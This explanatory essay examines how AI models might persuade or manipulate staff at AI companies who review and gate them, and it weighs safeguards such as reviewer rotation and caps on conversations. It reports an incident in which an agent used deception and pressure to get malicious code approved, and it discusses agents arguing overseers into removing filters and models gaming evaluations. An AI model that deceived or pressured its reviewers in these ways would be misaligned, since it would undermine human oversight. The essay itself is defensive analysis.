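Linch gives these experiments much less weight than their headline results might suggest. In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that current AI was somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion. The experiments point to the top of that range or above it. But if AI were generally more persuasive than professionals, its effects should by now be obvious outside the laboratory, and they mostly aren't. Linch trusts this overall impression more than the few available experiments, which used contrived tasks, and thinks we can learn little about larger donations from one of less than a pound.

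Linch also presents evidence for the opposite view, that experiments understate what models can do. In a test by OpenAI, paid raters judged GPT-4o's written arguments better than about 78% of those written by people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum itself, it did better than about 98% of users. Its posts also included lies about who was writing. Linch thinks the lies made the experiment more realistic as well as unethical, since anyone who used AI to manipulate people would also lie.

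The raters scored the quality of an argument, while the forum's users reported whether it had changed their minds, so the gap between 78% and 98% is not a clean measure of hidden ability. The Zurich result does show that a model can do very well with people who don't know they are in an experiment, though those people had asked to hear opposing arguments and may have been unusually easy to persuade.

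Which of these views applies to company staff depends on why AI has had so little visible influence in the world. Part of the reason is probably that few people will sit through a long written exchange with someone who wants to change their mind. Hackenburg's team acknowledge that their conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. But employees of AI companies already read and answer a model's messages for hours every day, so Linch's discount should be smaller for them than for voters or shoppers.

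Employees may also be more easily influenced by a model that has been useful to them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a far more capable AI could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy, such as distrusting a long-standing adviser because of evidence the AI supplied, and that it would not have to convince anyone of an absurdity like 1 + 1 = 3. A related comment, *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?*, adds that such an AI might not need great skill as a persuader, because decision-makers would already trust it after a long run of successes. These arguments are about future systems and are not based on measurements. But giving a familiar model slightly more access than the rules intend would be a small step of this kind, and it would look more like over-reliance than like losing a debate.

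### How readily models encourage delusions

On ability, then, the third premise looks sound. The evidence on propensity is more mixed, and some of it is encouraging.

Nicholls's team studied how models behave late in a delusional conversation. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a conversation of 116 turns with an OpenAI model. By the end, the model had adopted a name and claimed to be conscious. The team then gave this transcript to five other models as though it were their own conversation, followed by a new message from Lee, such as one saying he planned to stop taking his medication. Each model answered most of these messages after all 116 turns, after only the first 50 and with no history, so that the team could compare its replies. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk, which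 included endorsing or adding to the delusion, and for safety, which included questioning it and suggesting help.

| Model | Release | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

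GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full transcript. This was the original version, from before the updates that made it notoriously sycophantic. Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies as the history grew. The four newer models all came out within 23 days of one another, so the large differences between them must come more from how the companies trained them than from how advanced the technology was. Luke Nicholls told 404 Media (*Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*) that the better results show that safer models are technically feasible, but that commercial pressure to release models quickly leaves some companies little time for this work.

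The study has one fictional user and usually one reply per model to each message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises it for covering only five models, using a loosely controlled script, and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The last criticism seems too strong, because a chatbot in the transcript claims to be conscious and several of Lee's messages are about his relationship with it.

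The pattern is less clear in real conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them, and had a range of older and newer models write the chatbot's next reply. GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief, 32% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o and about 16% for the newer GPT-5.4. Larger models weren't reliably better either. Claude Opus 4.7 produced replies that encouraged a personal bond 27% of the time, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Setting a model to reason for longer made little difference.

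A longer history made GPT-5.4 somewhat more likely to write delusional replies, whereas the closely related GPT-5.2 had become more careful with Lee. One possible reason is that Lee's condition is unmistakable by the end of the transcript, while the signs in real users' messages may be weaker. If so, the simulated study may overstate how well the safer models would do with an employee who is slowly coming to believe an odd but respectable-sounding theory. Moore and colleagues also warn that their test may understate the problem, because it leaves out features of real products such as memory between conversations.

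### How readily models persuade on request

Both studies examined models that go along with a user. The research organisation FAR.AI has tested whether models will try to persuade someone when instructed to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a test in which a model is given a position to argue for and talks to a simulated user. The positions range from the claim that cake is better than pie to support for terrorism. The test counts the model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they work.

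In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade users on clearly harmful topics in about a quarter of cases. FAR.AI told the companies about its results. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic then made far fewer attempts, as did an updated version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users on these topics.

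Google's newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, had moved the other way. It complied with nearly every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers set it to reason for longer, its compliance rate on harmful topics fell from around 90% to around 25%. In its own tests, Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more readily than its predecessors. Google did not establish that the model manipulated people more effectively, but Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled and that Google had too few data points to rule out chance.

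These results show that a more capable model need not be more willing to persuade people of terrible things. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still refused only 15% to 20% of the time, up from almost never, when told to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, the topic closest to a gatekeeper's work. An employee or intruder could misuse a model by giving it such instructions. The test doesn't measure whether a model would try to influence a reviewer unprompted.

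### Demski's three trajectories

In 2025 Demski described three ways the problem might develop. In the first, the leading companies have understood the danger, the training that made recent models safer keeps improving, and people who have not yet been affected are largely out of danger. In the second, competition leads companies to take as much risk as the public will tolerate, and they correct a model only after an outcry, while the models grow more persuasive. In the third, newer models seem safer because they are better at guessing when someone is testing or watching them, but they still influence people, choosing fewer of them and more carefully.

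The record of OpenAI and Anthropic since then mostly fits the first trajectory, and the erratic results from Google's models fit the second. Companies may well be on different trajectories, which would mean an employee's risk depends partly on where they work.

The third trajectory is much harder to assess, because a model that behaved well only under observation would also get good scores. *DelusionEval* provides a little evidence against it. Its excerpts come from real users' conversations, which should be harder to recognise as a test than a researcher's script, and GPT-5.4 still did far better on them than GPT-4o. But a model might detect other signs of a test, and a strategic model would have no obvious reason to encourage delusions in the general public. The third trajectory involves rare attempts to persuade carefully chosen people, so an average over hundreds of ordinary conversations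 is a poor way to detect them.

### The July 2026 incident

A rare attempt at deliberate persuasion came to light in the summer of 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, whose maintainer decides which changes to accept. When people questioned the code, the agent used deception and pressure to try to get it approved, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

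The maintainer was a gatekeeper, since the agent needed his approval to reach its goal. He refused after a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, Sinan Can Demir, warned him that the code was malicious. Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI, and its replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion, according to SC Media (2026). He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and found that he had been right.

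Demir's doubt ended when he checked the code itself instead of continuing the argument. He used Claude, which belongs to the same family of models as Mythos 5, so a shared weakness could have misled him a second time (a correlated failure). It didn't, perhaps because he asked about the code in a fresh conversation, where nothing favored a particular answer.

AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. These figures do not show how often agents attempted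 persuasion, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort by a single agent and many did not involve persuading anybody.

Outside experts disagreed about what the behaviour meant. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compares it to the old problem of systems that find unintended shortcuts to a goal. In her view, the agents hacked because people built them to hack and put them in a permissive environment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers keep choosing routes that nobody authorised, even though those developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

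Both accounts can be right, and neither requires the agent to have had an aim of its own. The incident is evidence of strategy only in the limited sense that the agent tried to influence someone because his approval would have helped it finish an assigned task. That is still the sense that matters to a gatekeeper. An internal model that must finish a task by evening and needs a reviewer's permission is in a similar position.

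In October, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour in the incident severe, and not just an artefact of the test. The company had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after several disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

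One failed attempt proves that such attempts can happen without specific prompting, but not how often they happen or how often they would succeed. Failures like this one may be easier to discover than successes. The attempt also makes the good news about newer models less reassuring. Mythos 5, among the most capable models of its time, accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in about a third of the runs, while five of the seven models tested accounted for none.

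AISI emphasises that the public cannot use these models in the configurations it tested. That is a good reason not to expect similar behaviour from an ordinary chatbot, but it is less reassuring for people who test models with safeguards removed or use them before release. AISI concludes that capable agents in internal research and other privileged settings are now a source of risk in their own right. In several of the cases it examined, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a person staying alert.

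## Telling manipulation from a reasoned change of mind

In July 2026, the student Sinan Can Demir argued with an AI agent about whether its code was malicious, and he was right not to let it change his mind. If the code had been harmless, the same firmness would have been a mistake. Reviewers at AI companies have to decide all the time whether to hold firm, because a model that has read far more of the code than they have will often be right when they disagree. A company therefore also needs a way to tell a good change of mind from a bad one, whereas the argument from the cases treats a persuaded employee as a failure.

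### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which define manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, tricking them, or putting pressure on them.

In the strict sense, bypassing reason means influencing someone without any conscious thought on their part, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Hardly anything a chatbot writes could qualify, since the user has to read it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a looser version, in which manipulation is influence that a person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. Framing can influence people this way. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that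 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Similarly, a reviewer might approve code when told that it passed 98% of its tests, but ask questions when told that it failed one test in fifty.

Guilt trips and nagging don't fit this version, because the target can hardly miss them. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds a practical objection. If manipulation is hidden by definition, the obvious remedy is to teach people to spot it, which shifts the burden onto the victims. An AI company that accepted this definition might train its staff to spot manipulation when it should be fixing its model.

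On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an unsuitable emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. A model could do this without lying if it told a manager only true things about a planned release but dwelt on the trivial risks until the manager forgot the serious one. The agent that used deception to get its code approved in July is a plainer example. The account leaves out emotional blackmail, in which the target may understand the situation perfectly.

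The pressure account covers emotional blackmail. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. A model lacks a doctor's standing, but it can answer every refusal within seconds with another long justification, until a tired reviewer approves the change just to end the exchange. A model could also put pressure on a red-teamer by writing that the tests distress it. It is harder to say whether that would be manipulation, because if the distress were real, it would be a good reason to stop.

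### Manipulation without intent

Many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Noggle gives the example of software that tests different versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells the most. The software could settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it. One could respond that manipulation needs no intention, or that the software only does something resembling manipulation.

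Klenk considers influence manipulative when it aims at an effect and the means weren't chosen in order to show people good reasons. This test can apply to what a system is built to do, so nobody has to work out what the system itself intends. Training a model on users' ratings comes close to counting as manipulative under this test, because giving good reasons is only one way to get a high rating.

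The words of a conversation may therefore not reveal whether manipulation took place. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. A colleague who reads the log might find nothing wrong with a manipulative exchange. A model might also use a sound argument only because it was the most effective one available. On Klenk's account that is still manipulation, even though the employee has acquired a true belief for a good reason.

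A company therefore has to examine the employee's change of mind separately from the model's conduct. Definitions used by researchers who test models help with this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) states that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people who have been rationally persuaded authentically endorse their new beliefs, but warns that such persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation.

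These definitions suggest three questions to ask about any case. Would the person probably have reached a different view if the claim had been false? Would the person still endorse the change after learning how it came about? And can colleagues who never spoke to the model check the reasons? The question about endorsement is the least reliable, because someone whom a model has thoroughly manipulated may endorse the change enthusiastically. Blake Lemoine, for example, knew how LaMDA worked and still stood by his belief that it was sentient.

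### An engineer and a correct proof

Suppose an engineer thinks a filter on an agent's network requests is essential. The agent writes a proof that its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, already blocks every request the filter would block. The engineer works through the proof, finds no mistake and agrees to remove the filter.

The proof tracks the truth, because no correct proof could exist if the sandbox let one of those requests through. It would also survive disclosure. If the engineer later learned that the company had rewarded the agent for speed, and that the agent had tried and failed to prove the same thing about forty other safeguards, that would be a reason to watch the agent more closely, but the proof would be just as good. Colleagues could check it line by line, or with proof-checking software, without talking to the agent.

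The engineer has changed their mind for good reasons by all of these tests, but removing the filter could still be a mistake. The proof covers the sandbox only as it is configured today, and someone may change a setting next month. More importantly, the filter is a backup in case the sandbox fails, so it is supposed to be redundant while the sandbox works. The agent has proved that redundancy, but this doesn't settle whether the filter should be removed. If the agent moved from the first claim to the second in a confident last paragraph, a reviewer should check that step most carefully.

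### A red-teamer and the moral status of a model

Suppose a red-teamer starts out sure that an internal model is only a tool. After six weeks of provoking it, they report that it may have moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. They propose that the company limit one especially harsh kind of test.

If the report rests on the model's own statements about suffering, the process probably did not track the truth. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who heads Microsoft's AI work, explains why in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, an attack on Anthropic's approach. He points out that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes the company as "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being with moral status. Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and Suleyman thinks its developers take this as a sign that it may have an inner self. He calls this circular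 reasoning. The document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), also lists several Claude models among its authors, so it could be difficult to trace where an idea about Claude's nature began.

Suleyman is right that a model trained to treat its moral status as an open question would do so whether or not it had moral status. But a company that trained its model to deny having feelings would get denials just as reliably. The model's statements are weak evidence either way, so the red-teamer needs other reasons. These might include a philosophical argument, or a comparison of the model's internal workings with what scientists think consciousness requires. Colleagues could check reasons like these, but not a feeling, after six weeks of conversation, that the model was conscious.

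A useful test would be whether the red-teamer remains concerned after learning that the company trained the model to discuss its status in just this way. If the concern disappears, it rested on the model's statements. A red-teamer who is still concerned should be able to write down why.

The claim that a model *may* have moral status is also modest, and people can reach it without talking to the model. Anthropic holds this view as a company. In October 2026, Business Standard reported that Anthropic had banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, with exceptions that include research. The red-teamer's report would mostly restate company policy at Anthropic, but at Microsoft it would contradict the head of AI. The six weeks of conversation could be identical at both companies, so how strange a belief sounds to management is a poor guide to how someone came to hold it.

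Suleyman further argues that consciousness probably depends on biology, which, if true, would count against the red-teamer's conclusion. He also argues that a model trained to think it might have rights could become impossible to control. He calls Anthropic's course a dangerous mistake, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) describes a podcast interview in which he repeated this view. The argument about control concerns training and doesn't affect whether the red-teamer is right, because an idea can be true and still be dangerous to teach a model. According to Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed*, Suleyman wants companies to keep speculation about an AI's inner life out of training and publish it separately for public review, which would leave the red-teamer free to raise the concern.

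Anthropic has acted on a model's stated wishes at least once. In February 2026, after withdrawing an older model, Claude Opus 3, the company interviewed it about its preferences. The model's replies included a wish to keep sharing its reflections in public, and Anthropic set up a blog for it. Suleyman sees this as a company treating software as though it had feelings. The episode is weak evidence that the model persuaded anyone, because Anthropic chose to ask for its preferences and did so openly. Anthropic also gave up little by setting up the blog. A request for fewer tests or wider access would deserve far more scrutiny, even if the model expressed it in the same words.

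### A reviewer who relaxes checks

Suppose a reviewer has carefully read 400 changes written by a model over several months and found no faults. The reviewer then starts reading only one change in ten.

The model never argued for this, so it is over-reliance and not obviously manipulation. The reviewer does bypass deliberation in a sense, by no longer thinking about most of the changes. Klenk notes that people do this whenever they take a trustworthy person's word for something. A long record of good work is a cue that goes with the truth, and Klenk notes that relying on such cues is rational.

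A rough calculation shows how far the record supports the reviewer. If 0.75% of the model's changes were faulty, and faults occurred independently, the chance of finding none in 400 would be about 5%. The clean record therefore makes a fault rate much above 0.75% unlikely, but at that rate a model writing 100 changes a week would still produce about three faulty ones a month. That may be acceptable for the layout of a web page but not for code that controls what an agent can access.

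The calculation also assumes that the next changes will resemble the last 400, and that the reviewer would have noticed any faults. It is almost no help in detecting a model that behaves well only to earn trust, since such a model would have the same clean record. After the reviewer cuts back on checking, new evidence arrives at a tenth of the earlier rate.

To apply the disclosure test, the reviewer could write the new habit down as a rule, such as "I approve nine changes in ten unread, because the last 400 were fine." Some reviewers would be comfortable signing this, while others would realise that they had never decided to work this way. Once the rule is written down, colleagues can check the record and object if the risk is too great.

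### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

In November 2026 a much larger version of the reviewer's choice became a public dispute. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the statistics show that they are safer.

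Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He argued that people should not give up governing themselves even if an autocrat made better decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) explains that he distinguished governance by AI from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often favours. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, including a statement in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to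 AI.

Amodei's distinction is useful for the reviewer too. A good record, which anyone can check, can justify relying on a model for a certain kind of work. But who should have the final say is partly a question of legitimacy, which a record of correct answers can't settle. Someone who moves from "it is usually right" to "it should decide" has gone beyond the evidence, whether or not a model encouraged it.

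These reports contain no evidence that a model encouraged it. Mills's sources are unnamed, and "some employees" could mean a handful or hundreds. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the expectation of a handover is extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, and that not all of them welcome it. An old Anthropic slide that came out in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", so a similar idea was circulating years ago. Staff could have picked it up from essays or one another.

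The two disputes don't divide people into the same camps, either. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman, who thinks Anthropic's approach to model welfare could be disastrous, agreed with Amodei's post about free will. A company that treated concern for models and willingness to hand them power as signs of the same problem would misjudge many of its staff.

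### Calling dissenters manipulated

A company that takes seriously the risk of AI persuading its staff also gains a new way to dismiss their concerns. A manager could answer the red-teamer's report by saying that six weeks with the model had obviously affected their judgement. The red-teamer would find this hard to rebut, because someone who had been manipulated would also deny it. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* mentions a researcher's warning that as AI grows more powerful, people will find it harder to tell when it is manipulating them. If that is right, a sincere denial will be even weaker evidence that a person has not been manipulated.

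Noggle's article ends with a warning about a similar mistake. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative, and the critic Sarah Skwire replied that they were too quick to suspect manipulation when poorer people made choices they thought unwise. Whether or not that criticism was fair, people can easily mistake their disagreement with someone for evidence that the person has been manipulated.

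A manager who was quite good at spotting manipulation would still often mistake a reasoned change of mind for it. Suppose that 100 employees raise concerns about a model in a year and that the model has improperly influenced five of them. The manager correctly suspects four of the five and wrongly suspects one in five of the other 95, or 19 people. Of the 23 employees whose concerns the manager dismisses, 19 reached their views independently.

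Other staff would notice, and a red-teamer with a moral concern might keep it quiet or take it to a journalist. Someone who noticed that a model was starting to influence them would have even more reason to say nothing, since admitting it could discredit everything else they had reported. The company would then stop hearing from the people best placed to describe the problem it was trying to prevent.

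It would also lose warnings unrelated to the moral status of models. Axios's sources described researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI as divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models at Anthropic, wrote in September that more senior employees are generally more worried that AI could cause extinction. These people may be worth hearing because of their long experience with the models, but a manager could use that same experience to discredit them.

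Suspicion is also likely to fall unevenly. Nobody is likely to ask whether a model influenced the engineer who removed a slow safeguard or the manager who grew more confident about a release, because their conclusions suit the company. But both changes of mind loosen control over a model, so a fair company would ask the same questions about the engineer and the manager as about the red-teamer.

In his essay, Suleyman rejects the view of Anthropic's developers without discrediting them. He thinks they are reading too much into what they trained Claude to say, but he calls them "thoughtful, principled, and intellectually honest" and argues with their reasons. A company could likewise pass the reasons in the red-teamer's report to colleagues who have not worked with the model, and separately check the logs for signs that the model misbehaved. Evidence of manipulation would be a reason to fix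 the model, but it would not show that the red-teamer was wrong, since people can come to believe something true for bad reasons.

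## Rotating reviewers, limiting private conversations and requiring a second person

An AI company often can't tell whether a model manipulated an employee or gave them good reasons to change their mind. It can still adopt safeguards for all staff without accusing anyone. For example, it can rotate reviewers, limit the length and privacy of conversations with a model, or require a second person to approve important decisions.

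Most of the evidence on these measures comes from banks, auditors and experiments on bribery. People who steal or take bribes usually know they are breaking the rules, so they hide it, and the fear of exposure can deter them. A reviewer persuaded by a model, however, thinks the decision is right, so fear of exposure would do little to stop them. They also have less reason to hide anything. Blake Lemoine, for example, announced his belief to about 200 colleagues.

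### One reviewer for 400 hours or ten for 40

Suppose overseeing a model takes 400 hours of conversation. A company could assign all 400 hours to one reviewer or 40 hours to each of ten reviewers. Which is safer depends on how persuasion builds up over time.

If every hour carries the same risk, rotating reviewers doesn't change the expected number who are persuaded. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per hour, that number is 0.04 for 400 hours, however the company divides the hours among reviewers.

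Rotation helps a lot if the risk grows with exposure. If the risk in any hour is k times the hours the reviewer has already spent, the total risk over T hours is kT²/2. One reviewer who does all 400 hours accumulates 80,000k. Ten reviewers who do 40 hours each accumulate 800k apiece, or 8,000k in total, which is a tenth as much.

But rotation can also raise the chance that a model persuades someone. Suppose a model persuades 5% of people within 40 hours and never persuades the rest. The chance that it persuades at least one reviewer is then 5% with a single reviewer and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten.

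| How persuasion works | Chance of at least one persuaded: one reviewer, 400 hours | Ten reviewers, 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk in every hour (1 in 10,000) | 4% | 4% |
| Risk grows with hours already spent (k = 1 in a million) | 8% | 0.8% |
| 5% of people swayed within 40 hours, the rest never | 5% | 40% |

The last row looks worse than it is for some kinds of work. The single reviewer has a 5% chance of getting all 400 hours wrong, while each of the ten reviewers has a 5% chance of getting 40 hours wrong. Both arrangements average 20 bad hours, but rotation replaces a rare, total failure with a more common, partial one. This is an improvement if the next reviewer can catch and undo the mistakes, but not if one wrong approval does permanent damage.

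Real persuasion probably combines these patterns. The feedback loop in the delusional chat logs suggests that risk grows with exposure, but the chatbots in Hackenburg's experiments changed people's opinions in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The tenfold gain also depends on each reviewer starting from zero. In the logs that Mehta's team analysed, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did the most to sustain a delusion, so a company that brings in a new reviewer but continues the same conversation loses much of the benefit. A reviewer who returns after a month away may not start from zero, since the effect of Costello's chatbot on conspiracy beliefs was just as strong after two months.

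### What rotation does in bribery experiments and banks

In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea with a game at the University of Bonn. Most of the players were students. Each acted as a firm or a public official for 30 rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, an invented currency. An official who accepted received three times the offer, but accepting carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings. The official then chose between an honest option and one that gave the firm 20 talers more, cost the official six and took three from each of the other 16 players.

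In earlier sessions of the same game, each firm dealt with one official throughout. When Abbink shuffled the pairs every round, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and officials chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. Firms could no longer reward a favour in the next round. Officials who received an offer also returned the favour less often.

Rotation could have a similar effect on a reviewer who has grown loyal to a model over several months. Lemoine promised LaMDA that he would do all he could to see that others treated it well, and he might have felt less bound to a system he had started talking to that morning. However, a convincing false argument would work just as well on a reviewer who was new to the model. Abbink's experiment also changed partners every round, which is more often than any employer could manage, and it didn't measure the drawbacks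 of rotation.

Later experiments suggest that rotation affects the person who decides more dependably than the person trying to influence them. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers. An AI company likewise has little reason to expect rotation to make a model attempt persuasion less often.

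Rotation can also help because a successor may discover what the previous person got wrong. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found that loan officers at a commercial bank tended to leave out bad news that reflected poorly on them. When they expected a colleague to take over a borrower, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting a problem did less harm to their careers than having a successor find it.

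At an Indian bank, however, rotation made lending worse. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied one-year loans to farmers who kept no financial records. The bank moved its loan officers after about three years, so an officer's final loans came due after a successor had taken over. The probability of default was 10% higher for loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term, 18% higher in the last three and 22% higher in the last month. Bhowal and colleagues attribute this to shirking. The officers had relied on personal judgements that nobody could check, so the bank could not tell whether the old officer had chosen the borrower badly or the new one had neglected the loan.

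A reviewer's impression that a model "seems trustworthy" is a judgement of this kind, whereas a successor can check a list of the tests it passed, with the results. Without such records, a red-teamer in the last week of an assignment may leave an awkward finding for the next person, who may assume that somebody has already dealt with it. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. *Do relationships matter*, a paper about what happens when loan officers leave, notes that borrowers may be reluctant to confide in a replacement. That problem does not arise with a model, but a red-teamer's feel for its unusual behaviour may be just as difficult to pass on.

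### What auditors and mandatory leave add

Auditors face a conflict like a reviewer's, because they check the work of people they come to know well. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over the role after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, examined 3,333 clients of six large audit firms and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. They found no average decline in audit quality as partners stayed longer, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it, though new partners spent more hours on the audit in their first year.

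This is only weak evidence against rotation. Everyone in the sample already worked under the five-year rule, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) found that auditors in China corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covered 128 studies and found that favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced until 2015, and that slightly more have been favourable since. The results depended on the country's rules, the type of rotation and the research method.

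Gipper and colleagues also found signs that partners due to take over large clients shadow the outgoing partner beforehand. Doing the same at an AI company would save the new reviewer weeks of learning, but an outgoing reviewer who trusts a model too much could pass on that trust too. It would be safer for the new reviewer to form an opinion from the records before hearing the outgoing reviewer's.

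Mandatory leave is a milder form of rotation. In its letter *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985), California's bank regulator, the Department of Business Oversight, called two consecutive weeks of leave a matter of safe and sound practice, though no statute required it. Its reason was that a large embezzlement usually requires the embezzler to be constantly present to alter records and answer customers' questions. The Serious Fraud Office's *$375,000 fraud detected while school employee on leave* describes a seven-year fraud that a New Zealand school discovered while the employee responsible was away.

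The largest collection of figures comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of workplace fraud. It reports a median loss of $65,000 and a median duration of eight months at organisations with job rotation or mandatory leave, against $128,000 and 12 months at those without. These are associations among discovered frauds, so they don't show how many frauds rotation or leave prevented. Organisations with a code of conduct also had half the median loss of those without one. A written code is unlikely to halve the median loss by itself, so part of both differences probably arises because organisations with these measures are better run in general.

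Leave would work differently for a persuaded reviewer, who has no records to falsify. The benefit would come mostly from the stand-in, who makes the same kinds of decisions without having spent months talking with the model, and who may ask why a check has lapsed. Somebody must do the absent reviewer's work, because the company learns nothing if a model's requests wait until the reviewer returns. *Two-week vacation requirement* (Truffle Royale, 2008), a post on a bankers' forum, quotes the bank examiners' manual, which warns that the benefit of leave can largely disappear depending on how the bank handles the absent person's duties.

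### Caps on long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft limited the chatbot in its search engine Bing to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and that users needed to clear the conversation at the end of each session. According to Search Engine Journal, the chatbot had been giving repetitive or unhelpful answers in sessions of 15 or more questions. Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* that the limits had risen to six turns per conversation and 60 per day by 22 February.

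Microsoft was trying to fix the chatbot's behaviour, and its notice gives no figures on what long conversations did to users' beliefs. Only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages, so most people would barely have noticed the daily limit.

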